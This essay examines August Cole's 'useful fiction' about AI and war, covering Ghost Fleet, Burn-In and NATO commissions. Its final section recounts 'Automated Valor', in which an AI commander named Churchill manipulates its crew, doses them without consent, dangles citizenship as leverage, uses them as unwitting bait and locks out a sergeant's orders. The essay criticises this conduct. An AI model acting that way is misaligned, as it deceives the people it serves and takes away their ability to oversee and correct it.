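# August Cole on "useful fiction" about AI and future warfare

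## Who is August Cole, and what does he mean by useful fiction?

August Cole is an American novelist and former newspaper reporter who writes about future wars, often on commission from armed forces. He and Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, wrote the thrillers *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a war between great powers, and *Burn-In* (2020), about AI and robots in American society. They call their approach useful fiction, meaning stories built on documented research and written to help an organization think about a possible future. They also call it FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence," a word they modeled on HUMINT, intelligence from human sources, and SIGINT, intelligence from intercepted signals.

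Cole came to fiction from business journalism. He worked at MarketWatch and then covered the defense industry for the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he helped break stories at the *Journal* about foreign hackers inside the Joint Strike Fighter program and F-16 sales to Iraq. He directed the Council's Art of Future Warfare Project from its start in 2014 through 2017 and remains a nonresident senior fellow there. RUSI's page *August Cole* lists him as an associate fellow of the London defense think tank and mentions his work on AI futures and ethics for governments, companies and nonprofits. That work includes leading the strategy team of Warring With Machines, an AI project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In 2020 he was also consulting on "creative futures" for SparkCognition, an AI company.

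The fullest account of how the method works comes from Cole and Singer, who also sell it. They founded and manage a firm, also called Useful Fiction, which sells stories, workshops and briefings. Its website puts trademark signs after both "Useful Fiction" and "FICINT."

### What the method promises

*Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, which Cole and Singer published in the fall 2020 issue of the *Journal of Future Conflict*, describes useful fiction as a hybrid of narrative and research analysis that should both entertain and educate. It can be a novel, a short story or a graphic novel, written by a hired professional or a volunteer who enters a contest.

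Cole and Singer first claim that stories help people understand unfamiliar technology. A legislator who knows nothing about quantum computing lacks the context to understand a technical report on it, but she can learn about it by following a character who has to deal with it in a crisis. Cole and Singer use the term "synthetic experience," borrowed from the political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave, for the sense readers get from fiction of having lived through events. They also say that stories engage the left and right sides of the brain, but this adds little to the argument because reading non-narrative text, such as a budget, does too.

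They also hold that emotion moves people to act more than understanding does, and that a story can make readers feel the stakes. Their example is the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that feared its 182-page report of March 2020 would go unread. The commission opened the report with a short story, "A Warning From Tomorrow," in which a congressional staffer has to draft legislation after a series of cyberattacks on Washington. It wanted to reach people like that staffer, and it put its policy proposals right after the story.

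Cole and Singer also argue that people recommend a good novel to their friends, which they rarely do with a PowerPoint. They point to the reception of *Ghost Fleet*, which they say had more effect on policy than any of their journalism or nonfiction. They support all these claims with a few academic citations and many anecdotes. On its website, the firm Useful Fiction has since added another benefit, "change management." It calls story the most effective tool for changing an institution's culture but gives no evidence.

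### The rules

Most of Cole and Singer's rules limit what the writer may invent. The story has to take place in the real world, preferably somewhere readers recognize, such as a bar in Hawaii or Union Station in Washington. Its characters have to be people who would plausibly be there, and they have to behave like real people. As a cautionary example, they cite a group of Hollywood writers the CIA invited in after 9/11, who had no background in terrorism and produced movie plots.

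Useful fiction may include only technology that already exists or is in development. Cole and Singer call anything else "vaporware" and criticize many military wargames and program plans for depending on it. The rule is looser than it sounds, because "in development" covers anything in a laboratory, including technology that will never leave it. They remark that even very futuristic devices usually turn out to be in a laboratory already.

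Cole and Singer also want every story to include what Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called "fog," the uncertainty in which commanders act, and "friction," the small failures that make simple things hard. In *Burn-In*, for instance, an FBI agent's augmented-reality glasses draw on face-recognition cameras everywhere, but the data network connects badly with the Washington police's older gear because agencies have different budgets and purchasing systems.

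They set useful fiction no more than a generation or two ahead. Paraphrasing Arthur C. Clarke, they argue that beyond that point the forces of change go in so many directions that the writer leaves science for magic. They mock weapons programs that plan confidently into the 2080s and ask how well anyone in 1980 could have predicted the present.

The remaining limits concern evidence. A writer of useful fiction does the same research as a nonfiction author, using archives, surveys of experts and interviews. The interviews also supply dialogue and small cultural details that make a scene convincing. The writer publishes the sources in notes, to give credit and so that readers can learn more. The notes can also heighten the story, because a reader who looks up an alarming detail finds that it is real.

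Useful fiction doesn't help if nobody finishes it, so the most important creative rule is to get the reader to the end. Someone once approached Cole and Singer with a plan for a version of *Ghost Fleet* about US health care policy. When they asked who the characters were, the person did not know, and the project went no further.

In *Stranger than fiction*, an article in The Parliament about NATO and science fiction, Cole himself said he insists on realism because when you make something up, you want people to believe you. This is a reason about persuasion. An endnote can show that a certain drone exists, but not that the war in which it appears is at all likely, and a reader impressed by the note may well forget the difference.

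The same point separates useful fiction from related kinds of writing. Science fiction writers may pick any century and any machine. White paper writers are bound to the evidence, as Cole and Singer are, but they present an argument without characters. Forecasters say how probable something is and can be proved wrong. Cole and Singer's stories are closer to scenarios, which describe possible futures that planners use to test their plans, without claiming how likely those futures are. *Stories From Tomorrow* (2023), a collection from the British defense ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, states in its preface that its stories are neither predictions nor pictures of the most likely future.

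Cole and Singer were less strict in 2020, when they wrote that FICINT could sometimes be "an act of prediction" and that its value might lie in what it prevents. The second idea makes the warnings hard to assess, because the event doesn't happen whether a warning worked or was mistaken.

### A small example

People often cannot trace how an AI system reached its decision, which is why engineers speak of a "black box." Singer and Cole (2021) dramatize this problem in *An Eye For A Storm*, a story for the Australian Defence Force. In May 2038, a young officer named Siobhan Freestone is flying toward a storm-flooded city to evacuate an embassy. An AI decision-support system, the Integrated Generative Combat System or "Iggy," has recommended her for the job. Iggy ranks people on everything from background and availability to how much their absence would hurt another mission, but nobody can see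 how it arrives at a particular ranking, and soldiers like to think it has a grudge against them. On the flight, Freestone guesses that Iggy picked her because of an embassy-evacuation exercise she did with the US Marines a year earlier.

*Microdrones, AI, and VR glasses* (Cole and Singer, 2021) republished the story on the military news site Task & Purpose. In that version, the line about never really knowing why an AI decided something links to a *Scientific American* article, where the novels would use an endnote. The article is about demystifying the black box, but in the story no human could ever really know why an AI made a decision. The fiction is more absolute than its source's headline, so the presence of notes doesn't show that the fiction matches its sources.

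The story also illustrates two terms that recur in Cole's work. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An Australian drone over the flooded city locks on to a vehicle near a Chinese diplomatic building and begins a countdown to firing, because someone back on the ship has loosened its rules of engagement. Freestone jabs at the screen on her forearm until the strike aborts. Human-machine teaming means people and partly autonomous machines working on one task and depending on each other. When the embassy's data cores prove too heavy to fly out with the staff, Freestone thinks of sending them through the streets in a robot submarine, and Iggy calculates whether the cores will fit and how long they will stay cold enough.

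A list of lessons follows the story, each with a question for the client, such as how training might include human-machine teaming at every level. In *An Example of The 'Useful Fiction' Writing Technique*, a piece he wrote alone about a NATO commander, Cole puts the lessons before the story. He writes that commanders will need to trust and teach their decision-making software, and that savvy ones will stay skeptical about the quality of its data. Putting the lessons first suits teaching better than testing assumptions, since readers who already have the conclusions will mostly see them illustrated.

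### The Art of Future Warfare Project

Cole was asking other people for such stories well before he and Singer published their rules. *Our Great War Synthesis* (Cole, 2015) describes a main mission of the Atlantic Council project as creating "Remember when?" moments about events that have yet to happen. The project's chief tool was the "war-art challenge," an open contest that used a different creative medium each time. Early entries included a Russian attack on a darkened Estonia and a cyberwar that began with a hacked pacemaker, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *We'll Need Science Fiction To Imagine The Mind-Boggling Future Of War*. Another contest, in 2015, invited artists to picture World War III.

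The second challenge asked for short stories about conflict in space. *How the Future War in Space Will Be Fought* (Cole, 2015) gave the setting as the last decade of the 21st century. Alec Medén won the challenge with "From a Remove." A war in the 2090s would break the later rule about staying within a generation or two. The rules may have become stricter with practice, or realism may never have been the main point of the contests. The Atlantic Council called crowdsourcing a cornerstone of the project's effort to bring in new voices.

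Medén's story appeared in *War Stories from the Future*, the free anthology that the Council published in 2015. Two other contest winners were also included, Nikolas Katsimpras with a story about the outbreak of a great-power war and Ashley Henley with one about a president's address after a catastrophic cyberattack. Gizmodo's *War Stories From The Future Is A Fantastic Military Science Fiction Anthology* lists David Brin, Linda Nagata, Ken Liu and Madeline Ashby among the professional writers in the book. Cole edited the collection and, according to the Modern War Institute's *August Cole*, contributed a story, "ANTFARM." General Martin Dempsey, who had just retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote the foreword. Liu and Ashby now belong to the firm's network of contributors.

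### Commissions and clients

A commission usually starts with the client's existing research. For the Australian story, Singer and Cole took the defense force's own report on professional military education, the schooling that officers receive through their careers, and worked its facts and conclusions into scenes of Freestone's training and mission. The stories for Dstl drew on the laboratory's research and on interviews with experts. Each story follows a factual note on its technology. After the note on quantum computing, for example, a Royal Marine tells a historian over a beer how an enemy with quantum computers broke into her unit's networks and drove the unit into the sea. Discussion questions or lessons may follow, for use in a classroom or a staff meeting. It is not clear from the published versions how much a client may change in a draft. That would be useful to know, because a client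 learns little about whether its conclusions are right from a story based on them.

NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance for future wars, was an early client. Its anthology, *Visions of Warfare* (Phillips and Cole, 2016), appeared in November 2016. Cole was guest editor and one of ten contributing writers. A company called SciFutures recruited the writers and gave them a profile of the future drawn from the command's own studies. In the foreword, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Lofgren called the book a proof of concept and said the writers had worked free of any requirement to be "realistic," nearly the reverse of Cole and Singer's later rule. The anthology still includes friction. In one story, drones guarding a dam in Kyrgyzstan fly blind after attackers crash civilian satellites into military ones, and the engineer's backup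 beacon fails because he never charged it. The questions after the story include when and where NATO will regularly deploy lethal autonomous systems.

Cole's next known work for the alliance was for the same command's Innovation Hub. In The Cipher Brief's *How NATO is Innovating Toward the Future*, the hub's manager, François du Cluzel, explained that in 2020, while headquarters was drafting a concept for future warfighting, the command's chief asked the hub for a disruptive alternative that looked 20 years ahead. The hub interviewed experts, ran an online crowdsourcing exercise and commissioned essays, including one from Cole. The naval news site NOSI identifies his short story "Known Enemies" as part of that contribution. He also wrote a story for the hub in which robot dogs malfunction in extreme heat and struggle to tell friend from foe. The finished study is classified, so outsiders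 cannot check how much of Cole's thinking the study used.

At least one critic doubts that such commissions are a way of thinking. In *NATO's literary fiction*, a hostile article in a socialist magazine, Bailey reads another set of the hub's stories, published in 2020, as NATO trying out language for a more offensive role. She does not name the authors, though she says one of them is at the Atlantic Council center where Cole is a fellow. Her politics influence the whole article, but her evidence is worth considering. In the dialogue she quotes, one official explains to another, as a position paper would, that NATO must decide whether it is a defense actor or a security actor.

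The Australian commission dates from 2021. The firm now lists Major General Mick Ryan, a former commander of the Australian Defence College, among its people. The British collection came out in February 2023, and its preface lists the college, Allied Command Transformation and US Special Operations Command as organizations that had already commissioned such projects. No exact date is public for the American command's commission, though the firm's website shows undated photographs of events it held there. The website also lists *Stories from Tomorrow* as a US Army commission, which must be a mistake if it means the British book. Cole has worked for smaller forces too. He wrote "Arctic Night," about a possible conflict with Russia in Norway's far north, for a Norwegian Army project on the year 2040. The journal Stratagem reprinted the story and asked three officers to comment on it.

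In February 2026, the national-security news site Defense One announced "Fictional Intelligence," a monthly column of short stories in which Singer and Cole use the method (Defense One, 2026). Singer described the stories as "not predictions, but tools for better thinking about today and tomorrow." The first installment covers space, special operations forces and China's growing presence in Latin America.

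## What do Ghost Fleet and Burn-In say AI will change?

*Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In* are the longest stories Singer and Cole have written with their method. In both, the machines mostly work as their makers promised, and the trouble comes from how much people depend on them.

### How a stronger force loses

The war in *Ghost Fleet* takes place in the 2020s. The Directorate, a group of businessmen and generals, has replaced the Communist Party in Beijing. It discovers gas in the Mariana Trench, in waters under American protection, and joins with Russia to drive the United States out of the Pacific. It attacks American electronics first, rather than fighting the US Navy ship for ship.

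Years earlier, Chinese designers hid malware in processors that American contractors later bought for weapons such as the F-35 stealth fighter. Jason Begley, an Australian air force officer who reviewed the novel for the Williams Foundation (2016), explains that when the malware activates, the chips emit a signal that Chinese missiles can home in on. The fighter then loses its main defense, which is being hard to find. In an interview with The American Conservative, which the novel's website reprints in *Q & A about Ghost Fleet*, Singer calls this a "hardware hack" and says that the owner cannot know about the flaw until it activates. He says the novel's claim that 78 percent of the F-35's microchips are made in China comes from a presentation by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

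The attackers also have to get into an "air-gapped" intelligence network, one with no connection to outside networks, and they do it with radio waves. Singer told Weinberger (2015) in an interview for The Intercept that the idea came from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, which showed the National Security Agency using the technique on others.

The shooting then starts in space, where the Directorate destroys the satellites that carry American communications and GPS signals. According to Stratford (2016), in *Review Ghost Fleet* in the CIA's journal, it has also found a way to destroy American nuclear-missile submarines at sea, which weakens the threat that might have deterred it. The Directorate then lands at Pearl Harbor and quickly takes Hawaii. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ghost Fleet* review mentions mines, tanks, armed quadcopters and missiles fired from disguised freighters.

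"Ghost fleet" is the real nickname for the retired vessels that the US Navy keeps in places like Suisun Bay, near San Francisco. Many of those in the novel predate digital networks, so they contain no tampered processors and lose less capability when satellites are lost. Singer expected that in such a war the two fleets might struggle first of all to find each other, as fleets did in 1944. He noticed that the Naval Academy started a cybersecurity major in the same year that it began teaching all its midshipmen to navigate by the stars.

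The American recovery in the novel depends on new technology as well as old. Companies 3D-print spare parts, the hacker collective Anonymous cripples the Directorate's networks, a billionaire's private soldiers seize a Chinese space station, and one of the main characters commands the USS *Zumwalt*, a stealth destroyer. Singer and Cole criticize a force in which everything can fail at once for the same reason. In another interview on the novel's website, Cole compares the book to a red-team exercise, in which people play the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. He says they featured the F-35 and the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship, because the Pentagon had bet heavily on both and neither had seen battle. He thought the military might do better with cheaper, simpler equipment that its users could modify.

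### What the machines do in the war

AI has a smaller part in *Ghost Fleet* than its reputation suggests. Singer counts more than 30 real robotics programs in the book, and drones fly for both sides, some alongside human pilots. The AI mostly helps manage battles. Singer compares it to the decision aids already used in Army command posts and on Navy bridges, and says people wrongly picture Skynet, the murderous network in the *Terminator* films. When the same interviewer asked Cole whether AI should worry anyone, he answered, "Concerned but not fearful." He expected crewed and uncrewed aircraft to work together, and could imagine an autonomous ship launching a swarm of drones.

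Singer argues that in cyber conflict and air defense, events move faster than a person can decide, so people become managers of the process. By his count, 30 countries already had defenses that shot down rockets or mortar rounds more or less on their own. But he adds that in a corporate data breach, the decisions that matter most come weeks or months beforehand and in the days afterward. The same is true of the Directorate's attack, where even the fastest battle-management software could not make up for the chips a contractor had chosen years before.

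Besides dependence on chips, Singer describes officers' dependence on superiors who watch and decide from afar. A four-star general once told him proudly of watching a drone feed for hours and then personally choosing the size of the bomb. Networks make this possible, and Singer asks what officers who have always had a superior watching and deciding will do when the connection fails.

Surveillance in the novel is nearly total but can still be evaded. At an embassy party in Beijing, everyone's glasses, watches and jewelry record constantly, yet a Russian general passes a secret to an American officer by chatting about *Star Trek*. Stratford, who would have liked more espionage in the book, takes the scene to mean that human spies will keep their role. The hint does little good, though, because Washington doesn't understand it until the war has begun.

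### Ten years later

In September 2025 the website War on the Rocks asked both men to look back at the novel. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) mainly take credit for predicting the rivalry between the United States and China. When they started the book, most of Washington was planning for more counterterrorism and hoped to make China a partner. They also say that cyber weapons, weak supply chains and increasingly autonomous drones were once marginal concerns and are now mainstream ones. They keep a list of "Ghost Fleet moments" that have come true: closer military ties between China and Russia, the Navy's retirement of its railgun, which they think came too early, and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire's entry into national security.

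When asked what had not developed as they anticipated, Singer and Cole gave no examples. They talked instead about information warfare and political division inside the United States, which they had lacked room to explore. In the novel, a young port guard films the start of the war on his phone, so his followers know about it while cyberattacks keep Washington from finding out. The novel also has a foreign-influenced isolationist movement that would accept defeat. They say they would write far more about these subjects today.

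As of late 2026, the Communist Party still governs China, and China and the United States have not gone to war, contrary to Ghost Fleet. Cole told Weinberger that he and his co-author had deliberately reversed the assumption that the party would stay in power. That makes the party's fall a premise rather than a failed forecast, but then they can't count other parts of the setting as forecasts only when they come true.

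Some of the claimed successes hold up better than others. The Pentagon briefly stopped accepting F-35s in 2022 after learning that a magnet in the jets contained an alloy from China. The material had gone unnoticed, much as in the novel, but the magnet could not call in missiles, and the Pentagon saw no security risk. The railgun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, is harder to judge. The Navy ended its program in 2021, Japan test-fired one from a ship in 2023, and in December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleships that is supposed to carry one. This renewed interest doesn't show that the Navy gave up too early, because that depends on whether the weapon can work reliably at sea.

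The billionaire in *Ghost Fleet* is the best match to real events and also the most misleading. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, and Elon Musk's Starlink satellites soon became essential to Ukraine's forces. Later that year, Musk refused to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The novel's billionaire uses his money and soldiers against the Directorate, whereas Musk's refusal raises the problem that the owner of a network can decide where an army may use it.

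Singer and Cole remain as wary of dependence on technology as they were in 2015. They cite Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American networks, as signs of a "catastrophic status quo." They compare some of today's AI enthusiasts to the officers and analysts of the 1990s who thought information technology would transform war, and they reject the idea that AI will lift the fog of war. AI systems have flaws in their data and conclusions, and enemies are already working to exploit them. When an American military professor called the pair techno-optimists who neglected the human side of war, they replied that he had misread the whole of *Ghost Fleet*, and the plot supports their point that misplaced faith in technology leads to the defeat.

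### Could so much go wrong at once?

Eric Murphy, a mathematician and strategist for the US Air Force, made a more damaging objection in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet* (2015). He accepts that each of the Directorate's successes and each of the American mistakes might be fairly likely on its own. But the plot depends on all of them, which he compares to predicting heads on every one of a series of coin tosses. As an invented example, if six independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of success, all six succeed only about 26 percent of the time, and ten steps all succeed about 11 percent of the time. Murphy adds that the endnotes make this worse, because they raise readers' confidence without making the war more likely.

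The coin comparison is a little unfair, because the steps are not independent. One tampering operation can disable aircraft, ships and radios together, which is the danger Singer and Cole want to show. But finding the submarines and destroying the satellites are separate steps, and each still has to succeed. In his review, Begley defends the novel differently. He says that the events are at least possible, even if readers find them implausible, and that they are useful because they make an air force ask what it would do without its technological edge. That is a good reason to discuss the novel in a classroom, but it doesn't help a planner decide how much to spend on preventing such an attack, which is what Murphy was asking about.

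Murphy also complains that the war stays conventional after the United States has lost strategic weapons and a state. Asked a similar question, Singer said a nuclear war would make "a far less interesting and shorter book," but added that both militaries plan for conventional war and that cyberattacks complicate the nuclear options. Avoiding nuclear war is a fair choice for a novelist, but it means the plot also depends on both sides showing restraint.

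### A robot on probation

*Burn-In* is set in Washington in the 2030s. In a burn-in, engineers run a device continuously to find its faults before putting it to use. The device here is TAMS (Tactical Autonomous Mobility System), a police robot about five feet tall. The FBI orders Lara Keegan, an agent who handled robots in the Marines, to take it on as her partner. Singer, introducing an excerpt, says she can't decide whether to train it or make the experiment fail to protect her own job. Schake (2020) recounts in *Bowling Alone with Robots* that Keegan's husband, Jared, had already lost his work as a lawyer to a system he helped to train.

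A scene at Ben's Chili Bowl, a real Washington restaurant, shows why such a test is useful, because TAMS hears better than any human officer but can't judge what matters. In the excerpt that The Portalist published, Keegan spots a robber posing as an employee. She has TAMS drop the cash for the meal so that he leans over the counter, and she drags him across it. TAMS reports from sound alone that four more people are in the back. She tells it to hold the man and read him his rights. When somebody opens fire, TAMS keeps reading because that was its last order, and by then it has moved on to a Wikipedia summary of a 2010 Supreme Court case.

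TAMS improves as it learns from Keegan, and she comes to rely on it. Casey (2021) reports that Singer describes the novel's "core theme" as the search for the best partnerships between people and machines, since the transformation is coming anyway.

The villain, Preston, has suffered a terrible loss because of automation and wants to punish the people behind it. Ankersen notes in *‘In a Narrow Alley’* that Preston, unlike Jared, understands that people made these machines and chose how to use them. Washington has connected its water, power and transport to the internet without securing them, and Preston exploits this to recreate the ten plagues of the Bible. His cyberattacks on dams, treatment plants and sewers flood the low-lying parts of the capital. Singer explains in the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Burn-In* interview that these hacks cause physical damage, whereas most people think of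 hackers as locking up files. He told Vercellone that the research had included interviews with people who worked on Washington's water system. In *Burn-In*, a review for a cybersecurity book award, Howard (2020) thought the story fell just short and declined to recommend the novel, but he judged the security details to be right.

### Work, data and a divided country

In *Burn-In*, Jared's law firm replaced 80 percent of its junior staff with machine learning. Trial lawyers also have little work, because software predicts each side's chances and the two sides settle. Jared now spends twelve hours a day on the couch in a virtual-reality headset, keeping company with a lonely retiree 3,000 miles away while an AI rewards him for being positive. Robert Knake, who calls this "the Robotic Future We Need to Avoid" in his review for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists other displaced workers,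 including accountants, musicians and Keegan's uncle, who maintained robots until other robots took over the maintenance.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found much milder effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched official records with surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including accountants and legal professionals. They found practically no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did find losses in American payroll data, and found them where Singer and Cole put them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment among their older colleagues held steady. Economists at Anthropic, which sells AI systems, reported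 in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, though hiring of young workers may have slowed.

This evidence counts against the order of events in *Burn-In*, though it doesn't refute a novel about the 2030s. In the book, robots take jobs in cleaning, food preparation and shelf-stocking first, and lawyers' jobs later. So far, AI has spread faster through offices than through kitchens.

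Surveillance in Burn-In relies on data that people have already handed over. Keegan's glasses identify faces in the street, and TAMS can use a face to find someone's criminal record or favorite playlist. Government and business share so much data that, as Casey puts it, individual freedom suffers. Access to this data and technology is unequal. Those who can afford it have moved to guarded compounds outside the city, and homeless people camp in streets clogged with self-driving cars.

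The novel has less to offer on biased algorithms. Cole and Singer mention algorithmic bias in their 2020 article as one way AI could widen existing divisions, but the political scientists Howard and Minter note in *How Robotics Shape Politics* (2021) that the novel does not touch on racism. The bias they find in it is toward strong emotion. Software built only to hold people's attention feeds them fear and outrage, even without a foreign enemy's help. Groups that once had nothing in common unite against AI, and some of their members turn to terrorism.

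Cole and Singer conclude from this that a country's plans for great-power competition will fail if its domestic foundations are weak or crumbling. The novel makes it easy to picture how a government busy with floods, riots and unemployment would have little attention left for China. Weak foundations are dangerous, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule because governments can repair them. The United States went through mass unemployment in the 1930s and, after years of public works and reform, won a world war in the following decade.

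Schake, a defense scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, objects mainly to the society that *Burn-In* depicts. She argues that past technologies took over hard and dangerous work and that new, often better jobs followed. In the novel, the new jobs are degrading, politicians can do nothing, and churches, charities, mayors and reporters hardly exist. Even the heroine has no friends outside the Marines. Schake finds this unrealistic, and she also doubts that a lone coder could cause so many connected disasters. She says policy will decide what AI does to society.

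She weakens her own case by accepting that wages can take more than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity, which is too long for Jared. Casey reports Singer's reply that the book is meant to prevent the future it describes, but the reply is less convincing because the novel doesn't show anyone preventing it. Knake enjoyed the book but found that it shows almost no response to unemployment beyond the table-service jobs created by the owners of Ben's Chili Bowl and a president's vague promise of a basic income.

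## Can soldiers trust a machine that fights beside them or commands them?

In *Ghost Fleet*, a human pilot flies an old F-15 fighter, brought back from storage, into battle alongside an unmanned aircraft. Cole said on the podcast of the Modern War Institute at West Point that he and Singer wanted to explore what the pilot thinks of having a robot as his wingman, including whether he can trust it to watch his back and not to endanger him or get in the way of the mission.

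Cole expected such pairings to spread because of the speed of combat. He said future battles will make analytical, tactical and even strategic demands that "totally outstrip" what people can manage today. He thought engineers were already overcoming the technical obstacles, but he also saw deep cultural ones, since soldiers would have to let a machine do work they had trusted only to a trained comrade.

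The Army's experience partly supports him. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, notes that Army helicopter crews first teamed up with drones in Iraq in 2006, and he blames culture for two decades of stagnation since then. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who ran the Army's work on new combat vehicles, said the real obstacle to soldiers adopting robots is the machines' poor reliability and ruggedness, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. Both men may be right, but a soldier whose robot keeps breaking down has good reason to distrust it, and an army shouldn't try to persuade her otherwise.

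Two American prototypes of the robot wingman first flew in 2025. Singer and Cole took up the same question for ground troops in *Across the line* (2026), a Defense One story about how Army infantry, armor and robots might fight together. It appeared on October 31, a month after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### A commander called Churchill

Cole went further in "Automated Valor," a story in which the machine gives the orders. He wrote it alone on a commission from the British Army, and the U.S. Naval Institute published it in its magazine *Proceedings* in May 2018.

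In April 2039, British and allied forces are fighting Chinese troops over the port of Djibouti. Three soldiers share an armored vehicle. They belong to the British Commonwealth Legion, which lets foreigners earn British citizenship by serving. Sticky, the gunner, is from Taiwan, and C, the driver, is from Poland. JoJo, a staff sergeant from Venezuela, looks after the onboard systems. Their commander is the vehicle's AI, which the Ministry of Defence has named Churchill.

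As a swarm of small Chinese robots closes in, Churchill takes the vehicle into a garage two floors beneath an apartment building, where a rocket hits it. Churchill's voice breaks up, and it hands control to the crew. JoJo cuts every link to the outside, but then he sees that Churchill's processing has surged and that a network connection is still open. The connection leads to a "cracker," an AI that a Chinese sergeant carries on her back. The cracker only has to make Churchill doubt itself so much that it can no longer manage its crew. It doesn't need to turn Churchill against them.

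JoJo takes off a glove and taps the others, so they feel a human hand instead of a signal from their suits. He covers a camera with his boot and draws a finger across his throat. The crew prepares to destroy the vehicle and hide. Then Churchill comes back, sounding as steady as ever, and JoJo demands that it verify its authority. It answers with codes, some spoken and some sent as touches through the suits, and all three soldiers relax.

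Churchill now proposes splitting the vehicle in two. The crew would hide in the front half while Churchill took the back half, with the laser, into the fight. It needs human approval to do this, so it sends the crew a simulation of the next ten minutes, tells them to review it carefully and asks, "Concur?" JoJo confirms. After the halves separate, C seems so baffled that Sticky asks whether he even looked at the plan.

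The plan works, and the crew learns only afterward why they were in the garage. Churchill had heard that the Chinese had captured another vehicle's AI, and it expected the cracker to come after it too. Churchill let that happen, using the crew as what JoJo calls "the bait," and used the contact to locate the captured AI.

### Breakdown and tampering

Churchill handles its own breakdown well, giving up control as soon as the rocket damages it, and C already has his hands near the controls. This works only because C can still drive, so an army that wants this protection has to keep training people for jobs that machines normally do.

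Real machines are much less capable than Churchill. Steckler reports that the best object-detection software that can run on small devices such as drones performs roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. In Ukraine, AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot.

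Tampering is harder to deal with than breakdown, because a machine that an enemy has altered may seem to work perfectly. The crew is relieved too soon, since codes can show that Churchill still holds the right secrets but not that its judgment is unchanged. Churchill returns from its contact with the cracker with a new objective, based on a location it got from an enemy AI. Planting that location would be a good way for the Chinese to lure a second Churchill into a trap. When C asks whether the Chinese know what Churchill has learned, Churchill admits that it isn't sure.

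The hacking is more obvious in "A glimmer of hope," the quantum-computing story in *Stories From Tomorrow*, the Dstl collection. The collection's opening stories have no bylines, so it is safer to credit them to the Useful Fiction firm than to Cole himself. The text on the Royal Marines' displays turns Cyrillic, and their drone flies into their own robot. An officer has to run from trench to trench telling people to stop using the network, because he would need the network to send the order. A crew that may have to turn against its machine needs a way to communicate that doesn't go through the machine, and JoJo's bare hand serves the same purpose as the officer's running.

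### The voice in the earpiece

The system speaks to each crew member as a different Churchill, picking the voice that will get the best performance out of that soldier. Sticky hears Winston Churchill's American mother, JoJo hears the ambitious young Winston of the Boer War, and C hears the prime minister of the Second World War. Over time the system also adapts its style, joking with some of the crew and cajoling others, and the soldiers grow fond of its quirks.

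Churchill talks differently to different people, as good human officers do, but it also reads the soldiers' bodies through their suits and couches and controls their stimulants. It tells C that it is raising his dose, but it doesn't ask him. It also uses Sticky's hope of citizenship. Before the fight, it says she nearly has enough points and that it might be able to "fudge it." Later it warns that she will not become a citizen if a hired gunship kills civilians at a wedding. When the others work out that they were bait, Sticky says nothing, because she has taken the hint.

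Her silence is the most worrying moment in the story, because the soldier with the most to lose has stopped questioning her commander, and to an observer this would look like trust. An army that surveyed such crews would probably find that they had great confidence in Churchill. But their answers would be poor evidence that Churchill deserved it, because Churchill is designed to make soldiers feel confident in it.

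Another of the Dstl stories, "A model peace," shows how such knowledge can be used to influence someone even without a chain of command. A British minister is negotiating the end of a war at the headquarters of a data company. The company's founder has already rehearsed their argument with her "digital twin," an AI simulation built from everything known about her. She resists, then does what he predicted and takes his demand to the Cabinet.

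Cole led the strategy team of PRIO's *Warring with Machines*, an Oslo project that addressed this problem. The project ran from 2020 to 2023 with funding from the Research Council of Norway and studied the people who serve with AI-enabled machines. It drew on virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character rather than from rules or results, and examined how to strengthen soldiers' capacity to act morally as algorithms spread. Churchill does badly by that standard because it makes its soldiers braver and faster but less able to judge what they are doing.

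### Saying yes without knowing

Under the approval rule in "Automated Valor," Churchill needs human consent to fight on its own, and JoJo gives it. But he has to decide in the middle of a battle, and C may not have read the plan. Even with more time, they would face the problem that Churchill has not told the crew the purpose of the operation. The crew can judge from the simulation whether splitting the vehicle is likely to work, but not whether finding a captured machine is worth risking their lives.

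Human commanders also keep plans secret and sometimes use their own troops as bait. But an army can question a human officer afterward and punish him. It is unclear who would answer for Churchill's choice. According to Churchill, headquarters knew about the captured AI and had not decided what to do. Churchill set the new objective anyway and locked JoJo out when he tried to give orders to the allied troops nearby.

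Approval under time pressure is already a practical problem. Steckler describes the Maven Smart System, which the US military has used to find targets in Iran. According to an official he cites, image-recognition software raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. One officer approving 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each. A hundred officers, each working an eight-hour shift, would have nearly ten minutes per target. Whether human approval is a real check therefore depends partly on how many people an army assigns to it.

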